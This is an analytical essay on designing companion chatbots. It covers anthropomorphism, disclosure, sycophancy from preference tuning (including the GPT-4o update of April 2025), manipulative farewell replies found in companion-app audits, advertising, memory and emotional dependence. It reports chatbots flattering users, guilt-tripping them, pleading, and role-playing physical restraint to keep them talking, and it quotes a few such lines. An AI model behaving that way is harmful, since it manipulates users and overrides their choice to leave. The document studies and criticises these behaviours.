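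The estimate of ten people is much less certain than the arithmetic. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chatbot would gravely harm 100 people a year, and the weight at which the two hazards rank equally would fall to 1,000. No ordinary trial before release can measure a risk that small. Psychological hazards of any size are also hard to measure, because there are no agreed measures of overtrust, as Winfield and Winkle point out, or of when a child has become too dependent on a toy. A team should therefore write down a range for each figure and check whether its ranking stays the same at both ends.

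### Harms that no total can justify

One objection is that the team should not add up such different harms at all. None of the 100,000 users suffers more than a bad hour, and none could reasonably ask the company to let someone die to spare them that. On this view, the number of upset users doesn't matter, but adding up the harms implies that enough mild upsets can outweigh a death. If the chatbot mildly upset all 10 million users every week, it would cause 520 million upsets a year, which would outweigh ten deaths at 500,000 units each by about a hundred to one.

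*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) describes a long-standing dispute between utilitarians, who weigh total benefits against total harms, and deontologists, who put duty first and hold that a good total can never justify violating principles such as human dignity. IEEE 7000 is closer to the deontological view, since one of its criteria for ranking values is that the organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.

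A ban on specific kinds of conduct is more workable than a ban on every risk of grave harm. Any product with 10 million users will play a part in some deaths, so the broader ban would rule out even a chatbot that prevented more deaths than it caused. The designers could instead decide that the chatbot must never encourage suicide or engage in sexual role play with a child, regardless of how many users or how much revenue they lose. They would then reduce the remaining risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

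Knox and colleagues offer a useful test for those remaining risks, counting a person as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. So a company can't excuse gravely harming ten people by pointing to the millions it comforts if a better design would have comforted those millions without harming the ten.

### Who should take part

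A team whose members all have their own phones may never think of the user who shares one with a violent partner. Better questions don't fully prevent such oversights. In *Eliciting Values*, 71 trainee IT professionals applied three ethical theories to three products and identified a broad range of values, but still neglected social and environmental issues.

For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues asked 22 people who rarely have a say in robot design about the ethical risks of robotic wellbeing coaches. Six were visitors to a science festival, twelve were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. After watching or trying a robot, participants wrote their concerns on a worksheet covering issues such as safety, transparency and equality. The researchers grouped the answers into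 four questions: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, who it is built for and with, who owns the robot and its data, and why it should be a robot at all.

An engineering review could easily miss some of these concerns. Participants in one group said they would refuse a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data, and they worried about having to "perform a type of wellness" at work. Another participant said that the robot's price affects whom it helps, and that without dialogue relevant to everyone "it can only talk about yoga and green juice". An engineer at the festival dismissed cuteness as a background concern, while other visitors said it helped them relate to the robot.

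Still, all three events took place at the University of Cambridge, and the researchers did not recruit anyone for being lonely, ill or dependent on a chatbot. Designers of a companion chatbot need to hear from such people, as well as former users, relatives, clinicians and the staff who read complaints. Winfield and colleagues recommend having psychologists or social scientists help frame the questions and interpret the answers.

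Participants also need some influence over the result. For *Welzijn.AI* (2025), a project on a conversational system for older people, stakeholders in an expert session divided imaginary dollars among possible requirements, including limited human-likeness and periodically asking for consent again. This forces people to set priorities and leaves a record, so the company would have to justify doing the opposite. But experts may have different priorities from the older people themselves, so both groups should do the exercise.

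The people who should take part in a risk assessment change as the product reaches new users. Winfield and colleagues advise a new assessment when a toy designed for one group turns out to appeal to another. Similarly, if teenagers start using a companion chatbot designed for adults, its operator should reassess it with teenagers in mind. Some places require this reassessment by law.

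## Deciding how human the system should seem

Designers can make the same language model seem like a reference book or a girlfriend by choosing whether it has a name and a voice, whether it talks about its feelings, and what it answers when someone asks if it is human. Whatever they choose, people will attribute some human qualities to it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They told everyone it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% of the participants rated it as humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious.

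The figure for consciousness is probably inflated, because the researchers used the word in their questionnaire. When they asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of respondents mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it responded, so a chatbot can seem human even if it never claims to be.

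### Saying that it is a machine

An operator can disclose that the system is a machine at the start, whenever the user asks, at regular intervals, or only in the small print. Disclosing it at the start and answering honestly when asked take almost no effort. People need this information to decide how much to confide and to know whose advice they are taking, and several laws require operators to provide it.

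Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may make it less comforting. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites research which found that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect. This gives operators a commercial reason to make the label easy to miss, but a poor one, since users who learn later that they were confiding in an AI may feel betrayed.

### Claimed feelings and life stories

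Designers can give a persona a childhood, a job and moods, give it tastes but no past, or have it make no claims about an inner life. The argument for a fuller persona is that people enjoy it. In the ten-country study, 76% said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how such a persona affects people. They made five versions of a model by adjusting its internal numbers. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of its own and acted as if it wanted a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to use for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

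People who had the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than those with the colder ones, both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting AI companionship in future. They also scored 5 points higher on believing that AI is really conscious. They did not find the chatbot more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. The warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment peaked when warmth was at about half strength (0.5), and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3.

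The versions differed in humour and friendliness as well as in claimed feelings, so the trial can't show how much the claims contributed. But it gives designers little reason to include them, since a chatbot can be funny without claiming a human past.

It is worse for a chatbot to claim that it needs the user than to claim other feelings. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that people are motivated both to seek comfort and to give it. A companion that says it is lonely appeals to the second motive, so a user who leaves feels she is abandoning someone. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that chatbots programmed to seem needy can keep users feeling obligated to care for them. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user whose chatbot had said it would be alone. The user knew it was a program but still worried about what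 would become of "her" if the conversations ever had to stop.

De Freitas would keep constant availability, validation and empathic replies, but remove simulated distress and appeals to guilt. That seems right, and by default designers also shouldn't give the system a life story.

### Warmth, voice and name

A chatbot that says "That sounds exhausting" is being warm without making any claim about itself, whereas "I'm heartbroken for you" claims that it feels an emotion. Phrases like "I'm glad you told me" fall in between, and most people hear them as politeness. A designer could ban the first person altogether, allow it only in polite phrases, or let the chatbot declare any emotion that suits the moment.

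The middle option has the strongest case. De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. A reply can show attention to what someone said without describing the chatbot's own emotions. A cold chatbot can also upset people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. Tastes differ, though, and some participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of adjustable chatbot personalities, preferred a rougher style because it felt more like talking to friends. Designers could reasonably let users control the tone, as long as it stays obvious that they are talking to a bot.

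Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. Some got a chatbot with a human emoji, a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), casual language and humanlike delays. Others got one that was warmer and asked more personal questions, and a third group got both changes. Each change raised the humanlike rating by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and both together by about 0.4. People wrote more to the version with both changes but did not entrust it with more in a game with real rewards. Brazilians tended to see it as more of a friend, while Japanese participants saw the version with the name and casual style as less of a friend. Each version had only about 100 people per country, however.

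The researchers, who did the study at Google, conclude that humanlike design is not inherently risky. Four minutes of conversation about food is weak evidence for that conclusion, at least for people who confide in a chatbot for months.

The evidence on voice is mixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged a humanlike voice could promote attachment in some users. But in a 28-day trial with 981 people, loneliness and emotional dependence did not differ significantly between those who used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Voice helps people who struggle to read or type, and a neutral voice helps them as much as an engaging one. A name is useful too, and users who choose it themselves are less likely to mistake it for a fact about the chatbot. Names and accents can also suggest a race, which brings in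 stereotypes. Artificial typing delays are harder to defend because their main purpose is to make a machine look like a person typing.

### Role-play that an adult requests

A designer can bar the system from playing romantic or other human roles, allow these roles without limits, or allow them with rules for stepping out of character. Adults read novels and play games in which characters declare their love, so a company needs a good reason to forbid the same thing in a chat. But a chat has no set ending, and the character responds to what the user says.

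Allowing role-play with rules seems best. The app should ask the user whether she wants a fictional character, because downloading a companion app is too vague a request to justify switching off every default. She should be able to end the scene at any time with a simple phrase. The Social AI Design Code calls for the chatbot to drop its character when the user shows signs of dependence. The chatbot should also do so in a crisis or when the user sincerely asks what it is. Sincerity can be hard to judge, because "Are you human?" might be a detective's line to a suspected android. The chatbot can answer in a one-sentence aside out of character, which barely disturbs the scene.

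### The dispute over deception

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, imagine an aged-care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. The residents lose human contact and come to believe that the robots care about them and are pleased to see them. Sparrow and Sparrow consider the residents deceived, even if they are happy. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, argues that welfare also has objective elements besides happiness, including respect and recognition, which robots cannot provide.

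Researchers disagree about whether a robot can deceive people if its designers never meant to. Some philosophers hold that deception requires an intention to create false beliefs. On this view, Paro, the robotic seal, deceives nobody if it comforts people without anyone intending them to think it is alive. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) focuses instead on the person who ends up with the false belief, whatever the designer intended, and argues that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. For example, a family might leave a confused father alone with a robot because it seems to understand him.

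One reply is that users knowingly enter a fiction. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares technological illusions to magic and performance. People at a magic show know that nobody is sawing a woman in half, and they enjoy the trick anyway. This is a good defence of a companion whose user understands the illusion and can leave. It doesn't apply when the user is someone with dementia who forgets the explanation, or a small child who never understood it.

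Another reply is that behaviour is what matters in a relationship. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, signal an inner state it lacks, or hide a capacity it has. The Sparrows' complaint concerns false signals of an inner state. Danaher argues that these are not best understood as deception, because people can judge one another's feelings only from behaviour, and a robot that consistently behaves like a friend offers the same kind of evidence.

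Danaher's argument works better for "I care about you" than for "I missed you today". Caring about someone might consist in how one treats them. But an ordinary chatbot does nothing between a user's messages, so its claim to have missed the user is false on any theory of mind. A story about its childhood is false for the same kind of reason: the events never happened. The argument also relies on consistent behaviour, which is hard to expect from a product that its owner can change overnight. Danaher treats hidden capacities as a form of betrayal, and this would include a companion that seems only to listen while it gathers material for advertisers, even if it tells everyone it is an AI.

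Disclosure prevents the false belief but doesn't settle the rest of the dispute, because people who know they are talking to a machine still respond to it socially. The heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika whom Manoli and colleagues studied formed deep attachments to the chatbots while denying that they had real human qualities such as sentience. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in online discussions. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, the users' perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions.

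Telling users that they are talking to a machine corrects a false belief but doesn't prevent attachment. If an adult understands what the system is, the claim that it deceives her is mostly unconvincing, as it would be if a novel made her cry. She may still be harmed, but experiments are needed to find out whether she is.

### A 21-day trial

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The chatbot was not more habit-forming either. In a survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group and 62% of the word-game group said they had continued after the trial.

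This is reassuring about light use, but a trial of this size would reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Ten minutes a day is also very different from talking to a companion all evening.

In the Replika group, people who began the trial wanting company, support or someone to talk to attributed more human qualities to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start did not predict this. People who saw the chatbot as more human also reported larger effects on their social interactions and relationships (0.52). They tended to describe these effects as helpful, but they did not score differently on a separate questionnaire about social health.

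Guingrich and Graziano used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between the desire for connection and the reported social effects is accounted for by anthropomorphism. The desire for connection predicted anthropomorphism with a coefficient of 0.54. Among people with the same desire for connection, anthropomorphism predicted the reported social effects with a coefficient of 0.30. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.16, a little over half of the total link of 0.29.

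These numbers fit a chain in which wanting connection leads people to humanise the chatbot, which then affects their social lives, but they can't show that this happens. People were randomly assigned to use Replika, but not to anthropomorphise it. Someone who feels that the chatbot has helped may then credit it with more of a mind, and people who give high ratings to everything would produce the same correlation. The word-game results give some reason to suspect such alternative explanations. Players attributed some human qualities to games like Wordle too, and the correlation with reported social effects was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika, even though those perceived qualities presumably didn't change players' social lives.

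A better test would randomly vary how human the chatbot seems. Kirk and colleagues came close by varying its warmth. The warmer versions raised people's impression that AI is conscious by 11 points but had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after a month. Designers therefore can't cite the mediation result as proof that humanlike chatbots improve or harm people's relationships.

### Do repeated reminders help?

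If people become attached to something they already know is a machine, it is unclear what reminding them will achieve. New York requires reminders every three hours, which must state that the companion cannot feel human emotion. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) goes further, calling for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations. Reminders are probably most justified when a user is losing track of what is real.

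Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may do nothing or even hurt them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasons. Attached users already know that the chatbot isn't human. Many confide in it for that reason, and confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone or, in the worst case, encourage a wish to die in order to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

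The first two reasons conflict, since a reminder that tells people nothing new is unlikely to give them a new reason to confide. The danger to isolated people is more plausible, but it is also a hypothesis. In an interview with Higley, *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. There appears to be no published trial of reminders on companion chatbots. The closest evidence concerns warnings that AI may be inaccurate. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that these warnings did not substantially reduce trust. Some participants seemed to treat repeated warnings as background text, while others took them as a sign of honesty and became more confident.

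The laws fit this evidence poorly. Laestadius wants research into when reminders should pause, but a three-hour timer could interrupt someone while she describes her loneliness. China's extra notice for dependent users reaches the people whom reminders could help or harm most. Operators have to comply, but they can randomly vary the wording within legal limits, then compare users' distress that day and their loneliness months later.

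### Two replies to "do you love me?"

Suppose a man has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a month without asking for role-play, and one night he types, "Do you love me?" The chatbot could reply, "Of course I love you. I've been thinking about you all day, and it hurts when you leave." Or it could reply, "I'm an AI, so I can't love you the way a person could. But I'm glad you can talk about this here, and it makes sense to want to be loved. Did something happen today?"

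The declaration of love would probably please him more that evening. But the chatbot would be claiming a feeling, pretending it had spent the day thinking about him, and giving him a reason to feel guilty about logging off. A notice at the top of the screen that he is talking to an AI would not make up for any of this.

The more honest reply stays warm and tells him what the chatbot is when he wants to know. A strict designer would cut "I'm glad". The closing question prolongs the conversation, which is justified here because he may be in trouble, but would not be if every reply ended that way. The answer may still hurt him, but "I am a language model and have no feelings" would probably hurt more, and it offers him nothing else.

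If a user asks for a romance, "Of course I love you" is a line in a story he chose. The designer should still cut "it hurts when you leave", because the user would still feel guilty after the story ended. If he then types "No, really, do you?", the chatbot should step out of character and answer honestly.

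## Choosing what to optimise and how to use what people confide

The man who asked his companion chatbot whether it loved him would probably have sent more messages that evening if it had said yes. A company that scores replies by the number of messages that follow will train its chatbot to say it loves people, even if the company's own guidelines forbid this.

How far a company's interests differ from the user's depends partly on how it earns money. Advertising rewards the company for every minute people spend in the app. A flat subscription doesn't, because each extra message uses computing power the company has to pay for, but it does reward keeping a customer who can't bring herself to cancel. Under either model, the company loses a customer when a lonely person makes friends and deletes the app. The two interests also overlap a good deal, since few people keep paying for a chatbot that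 bores or insults them. They conflict when what keeps someone using the product is bad for her, and ordinary business figures don't distinguish those cases from the rest.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference tuning can make a chatbot flatter people even if its designers never intended it to. Suppose that people comparing two otherwise equal replies pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. Under the formula for preference tuning, the reward model learns to score that reply about 0.2 points higher, since ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that flattered people half the time before tuning would do so 88% of the time afterwards.

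A second reward can offset this. If an accuracy score takes 0.2 points off the flattering reply, the two rewards cancel out and the rate stays at 50%. If developers halve the weight of the accuracy score, the rate rises to 73%.

Tuning a model for engagement can produce hooks in the same way. Any phrase that happens to delay a goodbye earns a higher score, so the model produces more phrases like it. Someone inspecting the code would find a target for conversation length but no instruction to manipulate anyone.

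### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

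OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

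User approval had helped both to train the model and to judge it, so the test had the same blind spot as the training. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. That is the right lesson, but this case was unusually easy to spot, and a change half as large might have stayed in place for months.

Flattery remains common. When Huang and colleagues tested 26 recent models against their Social AI Design Code, the models gave unsolicited praise in 54% of the checks for it. The researchers had selected messages that provoked such faults in older models, so the rate in ordinary chats is presumably lower. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke the code in 13.8% of all checks. Grok-3, 19 months earlier, broke it in 67.3%, so developers can evidently train away much of this behaviour.

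### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight turns, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and their likelihood of returning as 13% higher.

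In two further experiments, which used imagined conflicts, neither a warm, humanlike style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgments. Disclosure therefore does little to counter the effects of flattery.

Toning down an agreeable chatbot would probably have smaller effects than these, because the comparison was with a disapproving chatbot and some of the gap may come from the people it criticised. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison that set out several views without taking sides. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

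Their main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others.

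The most likely explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Friends have to listen, and they sometimes misunderstand and ask again, so talking to them may start to seem like hard work.

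The drop is small. A person picked at random from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than one picked from the other group about 56% of the time. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, which is where flattery should matter most. But a small effect can do a lot of damage when a company has hundreds of millions of users, and this one didn't depend on people already having weak social ties.

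### When users say goodbye

Companion apps also pressure people who are trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users of three systems said goodbye in roughly 12–23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. Pressure at the goodbye therefore falls mostly on the heaviest users.

The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies to these farewells and found manipulation in 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The tactics included guilt, teasing hints of something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint.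 None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, were manipulative.

Advertising doesn't explain the pattern. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The audit also can't show that anyone wrote these lines on purpose, since the models may have learned them from fiction or from tuning.

To test whether such lines keep people talking, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those averages rose to 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and to 42 seconds and 0.93 messages after a plea that the chatbot existed solely for them.

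Users sent the extra messages out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt, though guilt may take longer than a 15-minute acquaintance to develop. The researchers read 250 of the chats that continued past the farewell, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. One told the pleading chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite.

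Only some of these tactics make people more likely to say they would leave. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 43 after the curiosity hook, 70 after the plea and 74 after the role-played restraint. A company that tracked both messages and cancellations would drop the plea and the restraint but keep the curiosity hook, which delays people longest.

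According to Harvard VPAL's research summary *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. This gives users some protection, but designers shouldn't rely on them to notice the manipulation. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot should say goodbye without adding a question or a teaser.

### What to measure instead

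A company has to judge its chatbot by something. The table compares the main candidates.

| Target | What it can detect | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time, messages and return visits | Whether people use the product; available for every user | Counts a user who is struggling to leave as a success |
| Satisfaction straight after a chat | Rude, useless or confusing replies | People mistake agreement for quality, and many never leave a rating |
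| Later endorsement: asking weeks afterwards whether the time was well spent | Regret | People may never learn that the advice was bad, and those who quit rarely answer |
| Wellbeing surveys on mood, loneliness and friendships | Changes in the user's life | Slow and noisy, and the answer depends on which question the company asks |

Waiting a few weeks before asking users about a chatbot doesn't necessarily correct for flattery. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and kept rating it as more helpful than the alternatives. A company that surveyed only mood would also have missed the fall in social satisfaction, because the sycophantic chatbot did not affect mood any differently from the neutral one.

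Any of these measures also becomes less reliable once a company trains a chatbot to score well on it. A chatbot rewarded for wellbeing scores, for example, might learn to cheer people up just before a survey.

Designers would probably do best to reward replies that both users and independent experts endorse on reflection, and to be willing to stop a launch if users' wellbeing or time with friends falls too far. Usage figures are useful for finding faults and planning capacity, but they shouldn't be the goal.

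### A 6% rise in messages

Suppose a team tests a warmer variant of its chatbot and finds that the number of messages rises by 6%. The share of users who skip seeing friends in order to chat also rises, from 2.0% to 2.3% a month, which is 30,000 more people among 10 million users.

The team would need a large test to notice. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists), the number of users in each arm is:

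n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.023 × 0.977) / 0.003² ≈ 36,600

The rise in messages is much easier to detect. If the standard deviation of messages per user is 1.5 times the average, 9,800 users per arm are enough. A test of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the harm, and the team might report finding no evidence of it.

Usage logs don't record missed dinners either, so the team has to ask users. If one in five answers, the team must invite 183,000 users per arm, and those most absorbed in the chatbot may be the least likely to reply.

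If the larger test found exactly this difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.51 percentage points, or 9,000 to 51,000 people. Skipping one evening with friends is a mild harm, and for some people a relief. But the only thing to weigh against it so far is a 6% rise in messages, which in itself benefits no one except perhaps the company. Unless users of the warmer variant prove better off in some way, the team should keep the old version, or find out which part of the warmth causes the harm and remove it.

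### Selling to someone who confides in you

What people tell a chatbot is also valuable to advertisers, as Microsoft found with Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce. In a chat printed by Shum and colleagues, Rinna detects that a user is hungry, continues the conversation for a few turns until the user wants something specific, and then sends a coupon from a grocery store. Shum and colleagues report that Rinna turned far more people into buyers than coupon markets or advertising campaigns did, and that users received its recommendations very well.

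A discount on food that someone already wants does little harm, but a system that can time offers to a user's hunger can also offer her a loan or a gambling app when she is lonely. The user believes she is chatting with a friend, while a shop is paying to steer the chat. Designers should keep advertising out of the chatbot's own replies, label it clearly, and never select it by the user's mood. One test is whether the company would be willing to print its reason next to the offer. "Because you said you were hungry" would pass this test, unlike "because you seem lonely tonight."

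Large companies now set different limits on using conversations for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see, leaving out topics such as health and religion. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to sell conversations to advertisers, let ads influence answers, or show ads near subjects such as mental health. These exclusions help, but a ban on using health topics may not cover what someone says about a break-up or a weekend with no plans.

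### Memory, review, deletion and sale

Memory is a harder issue than advertising because users benefit from it. A companion that forgets a user's bereavement by the next morning serves that user poorly. But stored confidences can leak, and OpenAI observed that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happens generally.

Memory may also matter less than designers assume. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt increasingly understood even though the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations. A reasonable default for adults is to store what they ask the chatbot to remember, show them the list, and let sensitive entries expire, but children need tighter limits.

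Staff sometimes have to read conversations to find rare harms. Users should know this before they confide anything. A company can limit the intrusion by searching with software first, removing names from the extracts that staff read, and recording who opened them.

When a user deletes a chat, the company should also erase the memories it drew from that chat and, within a stated period, the backups. It can't easily remove what a model has already learned, which is a good reason to ask permission before training on private conversations. A court can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order applied to new chats for about four months. Storing less in the first place limits what a company can be made to hand over.

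Promises about users' data may also have to outlast the company that made them. The News International reported that Character.AI's app and business sold for $24.7 million in cash at its bankruptcy auction, which is a little over a dollar per user account. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy ruled out passing it on, so a sentence in that policy can protect users years later. Designers of a companion should make sure the policy rules out giving a buyer any user's chats without that user's consent.

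Regulators have so far enforced more basic duties. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no means of checking their age. A company could correct all three faults and still optimise its chatbot to keep lonely people talking for longer.

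### Giving people what they choose

Much of this advice can look paternalistic, because adults like warmth and attention and it isn't obvious why a designer should overrule them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

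But a designer can keep a chatbot's warmth and drop its automatic endorsement, since a warm style made no difference to people's judgments in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. This takes care, because three of the researchers behind the three-week trial had earlier found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

It also matters whether people know what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair". Unlike someone who knowingly asks for flattery, a person who mistakes it for an impartial opinion has not chosen it.

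People can also want something now and wish they didn't. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A user who has set a time limit or typed "goodbye" has already said which wish she wants to follow, and trying to keep her engaged at that point overrides her choice.

The objection is strongest for an adult who understands all this and still wants a chatbot that takes her side. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit hundreds of millions of people. Designers could offer a supportive style under an honest label, such as "agrees with you more than a friend would", and leave it off until someone asks for it. Most people may well switch it on, and some may then find their friends a little less satisfying. Adults can reasonably take that risk if the label is honest and nothing stops them from switching the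 style off.

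## Limiting emotional dependence, and ending a companion with care

Adults who choose an agreeable companion need some idea of how a year with it may affect them. Companion chatbots make people less lonely in experiments lasting minutes or days, but in surveys lasting a year, the people who rely on them most tend to be slightly worse off. Designers need to know how far these findings conflict before they can limit emotional dependence, which means relying on a system for emotional needs so heavily that the rest of a person's life suffers.

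### Minutes, days and weeks

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) compared talking to a companion chatbot with other activities. According to De Freitas's later summary, the chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The benefit persisted over a week of daily use but did not grow from one session to the next.

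For two weeks, participants in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) texted a randomly chosen first-year student, texted a chatbot designed to be consistently supportive, or wrote short journal entries. The chatbot did not bring the same benefits as the student. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Even if the result holds, a person with nobody to text doesn't have the option of texting a friendly student instead of a chatbot.

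Longer experiments have had mixed results. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games for three weeks and found no significant difference.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the largest of these trials, the 28-day trial of 981 people in which using voice instead of text made no significant difference. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers also randomly varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended, but this had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use either. Over the four weeks, people became slightly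 less lonely and socialised slightly less. But everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

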